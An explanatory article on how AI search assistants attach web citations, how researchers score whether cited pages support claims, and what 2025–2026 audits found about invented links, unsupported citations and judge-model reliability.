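# How accurately AI models cite web sources, and why a newer version can do worse

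## How a browsing assistant produces a citation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web while they answer a question. Each is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. A search tool gives the model web pages, and the assistant puts links beside some of the sentences in its answer. Source attribution means linking a claim to the page that should support it. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that somebody could check by itself. The attribution is accurate when a reader who opens the page finds the claim stated there or plainly implied.

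Citations don't always become more accurate as models improve. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, gave more right answers after Google moved them from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but the linked pages supported the summaries' contents less often, according to measurements by the start-up Oumi. Knowing how a link ends up beside a sentence helps explain how both can happen at once.

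### From the question to the screen

*How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum and offered three links. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening a day later. Nobody outside Google can see the run that produced this answer, but AI companies' developer documentation describes the steps in such a run, and the museum question can illustrate them.

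The model first decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude, the model searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. The museum question is hard to classify. The date has been fixed for forty years, so it seems suited to model memory (what a model can state from its training without looking anything up), but it is also obscure enough for that memory to be wrong. Developers can use instructions to make the model search more or less often. Some of OpenAI's search models search before every reply.

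If the model searches, it writes a query. In Google's example, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The museum question might become "Bob Marley Museum opening date". According to Anthropic, a model usually runs one to three searches for a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares several things. A search returns a list of results, each with an address, a title and some content. If none of the searches returns the Gleaner's 1986 report, the model can't honestly cite it.

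Some systems use only the search results, while others also open pages. OpenAI's web search documentation describes one action for opening a page and another for finding text in it, both available only to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Finding the text does not guarantee that a claim is correct. The Wikipedia page among Google's three links gave the founding year as 1986 in one place and 1987 in another, so a search of that page for either year would have found a match.

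Usually, only part of what the system has gathered then goes into the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. OpenAI lets developers choose how much search text to pass on, and with newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model first writes and runs a short program to filter the results. Engineers call the whole process up to this point retrieval. If retrieval drops the one sentence that contained the opening date, the model may still have the page's title and address, but not the information that made the page worth citing.

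The model then drafts its answer. It can draw on both the retrieved text in its context and what it learned in training, without separating the two. It might write "1986" because a retrieved page contained the date or because it learned the date in training, and the sentence would look the same.

Links are added while the answer is being drafted or afterward, and the product then displays the result. Companies handle this display differently. OpenAI requires developers to make citations visible and clickable. It also offers them a separate list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages cited, so a page can contribute to an answer without being cited. xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, has a setting that turns links inside the text on or off. Anthropic's search tool returns up to 150 characters of the cited page with each link. This helps with a quick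 check, but 150 characters of that Wikipedia page could easily show one founding year and omit the other.

### Three ways to attach a link

The most direct method is for the model to write the citation as it drafts, in the simplest case by writing out the whole web address. It generates the address as it does any other text, by producing a plausible continuation. Newspaper addresses follow predictable patterns, so a model can easily invent one that looks real. In *Hallucinated URLs with grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer who had asked for a "Sources" section reported that roughly 80% of the results contained at least one invented address, even with search switched on. This is one person's rough count, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

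A better method is to have the model cite sources by label. In its guide to citation formatting, OpenAI advises developers to give every retrieved item a short identifier. The model writes the identifier after the sentence, and software looks it up and replaces it with a real link. The guide's sample instructions include "Never invent source IDs", which implies that a model can invent them. Software can catch an invented identifier because it won't match any that the search tool issued. If someone builds this check, it can guarantee that a link leads to something the system retrieved, but not that the retrieved page supports the sentence. The method also saves time and money because the model produces the answer and citations in a single pass.

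The second way is to write the text first and look for sources afterwards. Anthropic's Research feature works like this. It is a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that several agents search in parallel, a lead agent combines their findings, and a separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Anthropic writes that this "ensures all claims are properly attributed", but a matching step can only ensure that every sentence is checked, not that the cited page is where the claim came from. If the lead agent wrote the year 1987 from memory, the CitationAgent will look for a page that contains it, such as a Wikipedia article, and cite that page as the source.

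That example also shows that the second way almost inevitably gives up citation faithfulness, which means that the model actually drew the claim from the page it cites. A page found afterwards may support a claim without having been its source. Some researchers try to identify the true source by examining the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, after it has written the answer. These methods need a second round of computation, and *C²-Cite* (2026) describes them as closer to interpreters than to citation mechanisms.

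Neither order is clearly better. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* and found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations covered and how often they were correct. With either order, the quality of retrieval had the most influence on the results. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the approaches that rely on outside evidence fetch sources before writing, while 18% write first and look for evidence afterwards.

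The third way uses software to link passages of the answer to passages of the sources. For documents that a developer supplies, Anthropic's system splits the text into sentences, the model marks the sentences it is relying on, and software converts the marks into exact locations and copies out the words. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Citations* says the results are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Because the quotation is an exact copy, users can confirm that the words came from the document, as the software developer Simon Willison has pointed out. But a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and a citation can be missing altogether. A later edition of the same page tells developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

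Google's service returns something similar for web pages. In the Euro 2024 example, the first 56 characters of the answer link to Al Jazeera and the following sentence links to UEFA. It is unclear from the documentation whether the model or a separate program creates these links, and the distinction isn't always sharp, since the model and the software each produce part of OpenAI's identifiers. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes "attribution-first" methods used in research systems, in which the model must select its evidence before it writes the sentence. These methods tie the text closely to the evidence but require several model calls per answer.

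### How a citation fails

The simplest failure is leaving out the citation. For example, an assistant might write that a museum opened in 1986 and not link to a source. Even if the claim is true, the reader has to take it on trust. Such omissions lower citation recall, which measures what share of the claims that need a source are fully supported by the sources cited.

A link can also lead nowhere. The assistant might invent one, such as a neat address on the Gleaner's website for a story dated May 12, 1986, where no page has ever existed. A dead link, by contrast, once led to a page that has since moved or vanished. A reader who clicks can't tell the two apart, and neither can an automatic test that only tries to load the page. Yet an invented link is the model's fault, while a dead link is mostly a normal result of the web changing over time.

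A bad citation is harder to notice when the page is on topic but lacks the claim. The first of the three links in Google's answer went to a Facebook page where Cedella Marley, the singer's daughter, had posted photographs from a visit to the museum, with nothing about when it opened. The second went to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening. Such links seem to be common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a cited link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the citations went to relevant pages, but only 48% supported the claim. Links that don't support their claim lower citation precision, which is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.

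A cited page can also contradict the claim. Wikipedia's entry on the museum contains both years, so it contradicts an answer that gives either one. The Star's article has a clearer example. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview answered that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among the 165 inductees. Retrieval had found the right page, and the error arose in drafting the answer.

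The last kind is a copy cited in place of the original. Suppose the travel blog had copied the exact date from the Gleaner. A link to the blog would then support the claim and pass most tests, but the newspaper that did the reporting would get neither the visit nor the credit. Similarly, a link to The Star's reprint of the New York Times article used here is accurate, but it sends readers to The Star instead of the paper that commissioned the work. Copies often rank well in search results. People who tested Anthropic's early research agents noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites that exist to rank highly in search engines, over lower-ranked authoritative sources such as academic papers. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

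### A right answer and a supported answer

An answer can be right or wrong, and its links may or may not support it; all four combinations occur. An assistant that correctly answers 1986 can link to the Gleaner's report, which supports the answer, or to Cedella Marley's photographs, which don't. An assistant that wrongly answers 1987 can link to the same photographs or to a page that contains that year, in which case a reader who checks will find the mistake confirmed. An answer is ungrounded, whether right or wrong, if its linked pages do not fully support it.

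Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish response failure from citation failure, using the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure, because no combination of the documents could support it. Giving the right date but citing an irrelevant document instead of the one about the capital is a citation failure. To measure citation failure on its own, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly. Each question came with about twenty documents. GPT-5.2 always cited the necessary document when one was enough, but when the answer depended on a chain of facts across several documents, it cited 87% of the documents needed.

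The gap can be far wider on the open web. Of the Gemini 3 overviews Oumi could assess, about 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi's standard for full support was strict, because it required support for every claim in an overview, including details nobody had asked about.

A citation that doesn't support a correct answer matters little to someone who already knows the answer. Other readers can't tell whether "1986" or "1987" is right when either could appear above the same Facebook link. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked in the New York Times, "How can you check?" Readers can search again, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save them, or discard an answer that was correct. The publisher whose reporting established the fact also goes uncredited, while a page that contributed nothing gets the click.

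### Model version and product version

When people say that a new version cites less accurately, they may mean a model version or a product version. A model version is the trained model itself, such as Gemini 2 or Gemini 3. A product version is the whole service on a given date, including the model, its search tool, its instructions and its display. Companies change these parts separately.

Anthropic's web search tool has three dated versions, separate from the versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, from February 2026, reports tests of the filtering step on two unchanged models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Performance on two tests of web research rose by an average of 11%, while the models took in 24% less text. These scores measure how well the models found answers, not whether their citations improved, but they show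 that a service's performance can change while its model stays the same. OpenAI warns that citation marker formats unfamiliar to its models lead to citation errors, especially on complex tasks or when the model is set to reason only briefly.

The same model can also have different search and citation features in different products. On Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI's models search through Bing and, according to Microsoft's documentation, can open pages only in Deep Research. On OpenAI's own service, reasoning models can open pages outside Deep Research too. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude as an agent for developers, includes web search but not the citations that come with it elsewhere.

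Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had replaced the model with Gemini 3. Google could also have changed the search ranking, the instructions or the choice of links in those months, and Oumi acknowledges that it could not know exactly what text the model received. Oumi therefore measured a change in the product as a whole. Finding out how much of that change came from Gemini 3 would take a test in which only the model changed.

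## Scoring whether a source supports a claim

A fair test of a new version needs a score for how well the links in an answer support its claims. To calculate it, researchers split the answer into claims, decide which claims need a source, fetch the cited pages, judge whether the pages support the claims, and add up the results. Every step involves a choice, so two careful teams can give the same answer different scores.

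### From an answer to a number

Splitting an answer into claims to check is harder than it looks. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, scored whole sentences because linguists have no clear definition of a claim. But one sentence can contain several claims. If an assistant writes that cups can be made of glass or plastic, a page about glass cups supports only half the sentence. It can also be unclear which statements a link is meant to support, since a link after two statements may belong to both or only to the second. Newer measures often use a language model to break the answer into smaller statements, but then the number of statements depends on how finely the model divides the text.

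Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as that the Pope is Catholic, because readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempted little besides the assistant's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. *CiteEval* (2025) instead uses a model to identify where each statement came from, and normally considers only those drawn from retrieved text as candidates for citation. The model recognised 98.8% of these statements and 93.7% of the others. Many of its mistakes came from confusing retrieved text with model memory.

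Software then downloads the cited pages, and a person or a language model (called a judge model) decides whether they support the claims. In Liu and colleagues' study, annotators marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A partly supporting citation counted in the system's favour only if no single citation fully supported the claim but all the claim's citations together did. The researchers chose this rule to avoid penalising a system for combining sources.

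Suppose an assistant makes five claims about the Bob Marley Museum that need a source, and attaches six links:

| Claim | Links | Links that count as support | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened on May 11, 1986 | A newspaper report | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| That was the fifth anniversary of Marley's death | A page with the opening date and a page with the date of death | 2 of 2 | Yes |
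| The building was Marley's home | An encyclopedia entry | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| It receives a certain number of visitors a year | A travel blog and a photo page, neither with the figure | 0 of 2 | No |
| A ticket costs a certain amount | None | None | No |

Three of the five claims are fully supported, which gives the citation recall, and four of the six citations support their claim, which gives the citation precision. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

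Recall = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

Precision = 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 63%

It is easy to score well on either recall or precision alone. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with twenty claims and only one citation, which is correct, would have 100% precision but 5% recall. Its F1 would be about 10%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

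### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual standard for support, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to this source, [statement]" is true.

In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The annotator can't check those words alone, so they first use the conversation to fill in the meaning, which is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia paragraph supports this if it gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, even if it never mentions his age. For some statements,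 the annotator also needs to know when they were made, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 but true in 2020.

AIS therefore allows some reasoning, and how much is a matter of judgement. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists three films' running times as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. People differ in what they know, so two careful annotators could disagree.

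Liu and colleagues applied the test to products already in use. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Thirty-four trained annotators evaluated the answers, spending about four minutes on each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, with a recall of 58.7%. YouChat had a precision of 63.6% but a recall of only 11.1%, which gives an F1 of about 19%. When three people labelled the same 250 answers, any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

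The audit also found that people rated the engines with lower citation precision as more useful. The correlation was −0.96, although it is based on only four engines. Copying from sources may explain this. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

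### Automating the audit

Human audits are expensive and hard to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically. It has three sets of 1,000 questions and fixed collections of text, cut into 100-word passages. It scores citations using a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

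To score recall, ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the judge to check whether the sentence follows from them. To score precision, it treats a citation as irrelevant if that citation can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still support the sentence without it. In the museum example, the anniversary claim needs both pages, so both citations count. If the citations together do not support the sentence, none of them counts.

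ALCE's average scores were close to those of human annotators. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, recall was 74.7% by the annotators' scoring and 75.3% by ALCE's. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's figure rose to 83.9% but the annotators' rose only to 79.3%, so choosing answers by ALCE's score raised that score more than it improved the citations.

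A system could also get nearly perfect citation scores on ALCE by copying the top search result and citing it. The benchmark therefore measures fluency and correctness too, and copied answers do badly on at least one of these. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, nine later studies reused ALCE as a benchmark.

### Measures for research reports

A deep research agent may cite a hundred whole web pages in one report, whereas ALCE used short passages. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave such agents 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields and scored their citations with a measure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness).

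In FACT, a judge model extracts every cited statement from the report and pairs it with the address of the page it cites. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the judge keeps one. Software fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether it contains enough evidence for the statement. FACT calculates citation accuracy as the share of each report's pairs that are supported, averaged over all tasks, with a zero for any report that has no pairs. It also measures effective citations, the average number of supported pairs per task.

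Du and colleagues collected these results in April and May 2025, from products that newer versions have since replaced:

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
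| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

A model can do better in one column and worse in the other. Gemini had by far the most supported citations, but its accuracy implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report, against three or four for Perplexity Deep Research. Accuracy is also averaged by task, so a report with few citations counts as much as one with many. If one report has two supported citations out of two and another has 50 out of 100, the average accuracy is 75%, although only 51% of all the citations are supported.

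FACT has no equivalent of recall. In the museum example, the ticket price would not be counted because it has no link. The two pages cited for the anniversary claim would probably both fail, since the judge is given one page at a time and neither is enough alone. Citation accuracy would then be two out of six, or 33%, compared with a citation precision of 67% under Liu and colleagues' rules.

The measure is still used in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026). Some other benchmarks also check uncited statements, which this measure leaves out. One is ReportBench, which checks them against the web, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

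*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues posted on the reviewing site OpenReview, builds two grids for every answer, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source the system lists. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources actually support it, cited or not.

Most of the audit's eight metrics come from these grids. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that match a mark in the support grid, so it closely resembles precision. Citation thoroughness is the share of marks in the support grid that the system cited. In the audit's example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are accurate, and ten links between statements and supporting sources, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness is a demanding measure because an assistant that cites only one of three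 listed pages supporting a claim gets a third of the credit for that claim, though one good source may be all the reader needs.

A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it. Unlike with recall, a statement with no link can still count as supported if the evidence is in any listed source. Two more metrics count the listed sources that the answer never cites and those it needs. The rest measure how much of the text is relevant to the question and whether answers to debate questions are one-sided or overconfident.

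The August 2025 results show why one number isn't enough. Microsoft's Copilot in Think Deeper mode had a citation accuracy of 62.1%, in the middle of the range, but 90.2% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. It gave only about three citations for every ten statements, and citation accuracy is measured only on the citations given, so it doesn't count statements that have none.

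### Checking the judge

DeepTRACE required about 80,000 decisions about whether a source supported a claim, far too many for human annotators. Judge models make audits of this size feasible, but the accuracy of the score then depends on the accuracy of the judge model.

A typical judge receives instructions, the claim, and the address and text of the page. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, ask the judge whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the facts in the claim. The judge answers each question with a one or a zero and a short explanation. One of their test claims describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it does not support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

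To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same pairs and compare the results. Raw agreement can mislead. If 90% of the citations in a sample are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the annotators 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

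The judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero, and a perfect judge has a kappa of one.

ALCE's judge had a kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Some newer judges do better. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.88 for a judge that classified citations along five dimensions, with 200 human-labelled samples for each. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims backed by exact quotations, the judge's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, close to the annotators' kappa of 0.85 with each other.

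Not every study reports kappa. In a sample of 100 pairs, Du and colleagues' judge matched 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, also with 100 checks, report a correlation of 0.62 between judge and annotators, which they call moderate. The results probably differ partly because comparing a claim with a short quotation is easier than searching a long web page for it.

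To make the task hard, Leung and colleagues planted errors, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerated numbers, in about 60% of the claims in a long report. They then tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and links. The kappas for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The judges caught most planted errors, rejecting about 86% of even the subtlest kinds, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that were good according to the human-reviewed labels. Price didn't predict accuracy, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. These results come from a single report with an unusual number of errors, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary answers.

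Other studies also found strict judges. In *Verifiable by Construction*, whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge gave the lower rating. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 sampled claims as unsupported that one annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AI judges can differ. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, one small model accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. Another caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted just 25% of the supported ones. GPT-4o was near the strict end, catching 92% of the unsupported claims and accepting 46% of the supported ones. When different judges scored the same set of AI-written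 answers, the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, so it is risky to compare scores from different studies.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how benchmarks for research reports test their judges and found that many ask experts which of several reports they prefer overall. An expert may prefer a report for its structure or coverage, so a judge's agreement with that preference is weak evidence that it reads citations correctly. In the paper's own study, experts agreed with each other's preferences only 55% of the time. The paper recommends having experts label each metric separately.

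### Where judges have trouble

Partial support is the most common difficulty. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a report on the accounting firm PwC described a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI as roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited. A yes-or-no judge must either pass a sentence with an unsupported number or fail one that is mostly supported. ALCE's judge can't detect partial support, so its precision scores are lower than those given by human judges.

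A more detailed instruction helps define the judge's task. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, the judge splits each claim into its factual parts and gives a middle score when the sources support only some of them. A paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a plausible inference does not. Some cases are still borderline. For example, adding up three running times is more than a paraphrase, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an inference that the judge should reject.

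Tables often call for this kind of reasoning. One query in Liu and colleagues' audit was how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child. If no single cell gives the answer, a checker has to find the right rows and subtract. *TraceBack* (2026) notes that existing attribution methods for tables do not trace both the final answer and the steps behind it to particular cells. A link to the whole page can be correct and still leave the reader to find the rows and do the subtraction.

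Evidence spread over several pages is hard to score even when every page is plain text. ALCE joins the cited passages before judging them, FACT judges each page separately, and the judge in *Dr.Credit* scores the pages both individually and together. Such evidence is also harder for the tested systems to find. In *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark in which models must point to their evidence inside documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the evidence when it was all in one document and 55.3% when it was spread over several.

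When the text of a cited page is unavailable, the score depends on how that citation is counted. The tool that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used to read web pages failed on about 15% of the addresses, because of paywalls or missing pages, and they left those sources out. Hwang and colleagues describe a benchmark that can give half credit when only a source's title is available. If 60 of 100 citations are supported, 25 are not and 15 are unreadable, the score is 71% when the unreadable ones are left out, 60% when they count as failures and 67.5% when each gets half credit.

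Unreadable pages also don't turn up at random. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that websites refused an automatic checker for 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses, depending on the model that cited them. Most of the refusals came from academic publishers. When the researchers tried such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages existed. A checker that treats a refusal as a failure would therefore mark assistants down for citing journals. Reddit also blocks automatic checks, and 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went there. Counting all of those links as dead would have raised its share of non-working links from 8.5% to 26.7%.

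For pages that really don't load, Rao and colleagues check the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They class the link as dead if the archive has a copy and as invented if it doesn't. The archive is incomplete, so this test can mistake an obscure page that has disappeared for one that never existed.

### What a support score leaves out

A claim can be well supported and still false, like the answer "1987" with a link to a page that contains that year. Liu and colleagues write that "verifiability is not factuality". A true claim can also lack support. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that had apparently never existed. Another report said that a British investigation of Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. A support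 score is good at catching this kind of contradiction between a claim and its source.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from how good the source is. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures, and *Dr.Credit* instructs its judge to ignore a source's authority.

Support scores also can't measure citation faithfulness, which is whether the assistant actually based its answer on the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful, a problem they call "post-rationalization". A reader who only wants to confirm a date may not mind, because the page confirms it either way. Faithfulness matters more to someone who takes the citation as evidence that the assistant read the page and would have answered differently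 if the page had said something else.

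## What audits of current systems find

The links in AI assistants' answers usually open and usually lead to a page on the right topic. Audits from 2026 differ far more on how often the page contains the claim, with figures for commercial systems ranging from below 40% to almost 90%. Much of this spread comes from what each audit counted, though the systems also differ.

### Relevant pages without the claim

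Onweller and colleagues at PwC ran 14 language models as research agents that searched the web and wrote reports with links. The team's instructions set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching, so the scores apply to the models in this set-up, not to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the public uses them. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

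A program divided each report into sentences and matched them with links. A link at the end of a passage also counted for any earlier sentence in the passage without its own link. A judge model then scored relevance and support. A page failed the support check if it contradicted the facts in the sentence, left them out or left them uncertain. The researchers calibrated this check by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of the judge model's decisions.

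| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Pages that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
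| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Without the three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), the simple averages for the other eleven are 98% for working links, 89% for relevance and 55% for support. Someone who only glanced at the linked pages would therefore notice about a quarter of the bad citations. The gap between relevance and support was 19 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 49 points for GPT-5 Mini.

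GPT-5 Mini also produced the largest number of cited statements, 1,272. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model mixes up its sources more often when it has more of them to combine. In a separate experiment, support did fall as two of the models searched more.

The scores should be read with some caution. Applying one link to a whole passage is a strict way to score citations, because the writer may have meant the link to support only the last sentence. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't come from 130 questions per model, but they fit 30 or a multiple of 30. If there were only 30 reports per model, a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance. The open-source models' scores are even less reliable, because these models produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

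### Invented and dead links

An audit of support assumes that there is a page to read. Rao and colleagues checked this more basic condition for ten systems from 2025, using answers to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench:

| System | Links tested | Invented | Dead | All non-working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
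| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |

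Every non-working link that four OpenAI models gave was apparently invented, rather than the address of a page that had since disappeared. A search index always contains some pages that no longer exist, so a system that copies its links from search results should occasionally cite one. The absence of such links suggests that the models were writing some addresses from memory, although Rao and colleagues couldn't look inside the systems to confirm it.

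Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran simpler searches. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent invented fewer links than most of the simpler systems, so a long research process doesn't have to produce invented links.

Rao and colleagues gave three models expert-written questions from 32 fields and collected 168,021 links. The share that didn't work, counting both invented and dead links, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the field. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In mathematics, Claude's rate was 4.0%.

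Links have probably become more reliable since then. When Onweller and colleagues tested newer models, at most 6% of the commercial models' links failed, even though their audit counted pages that block automatic visitors as failures and Rao and colleagues excluded them. But the two audits tested different agents, so their figures don't directly measure progress.

### Citing the original source

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells its own AI search engine and deep research agent. Its 100 tasks cover ten areas, including finance, law and medicine. For each task, specialists wrote an average of 39 criteria, and a judge model marks each as met or unmet. About five criteria per task concern citations, and they mainly reward citing primary sources, such as a company's official filing. A report that accurately cites a newspaper article about the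 filing can lose points, so a low citation score doesn't mean the links fail to support the claims.

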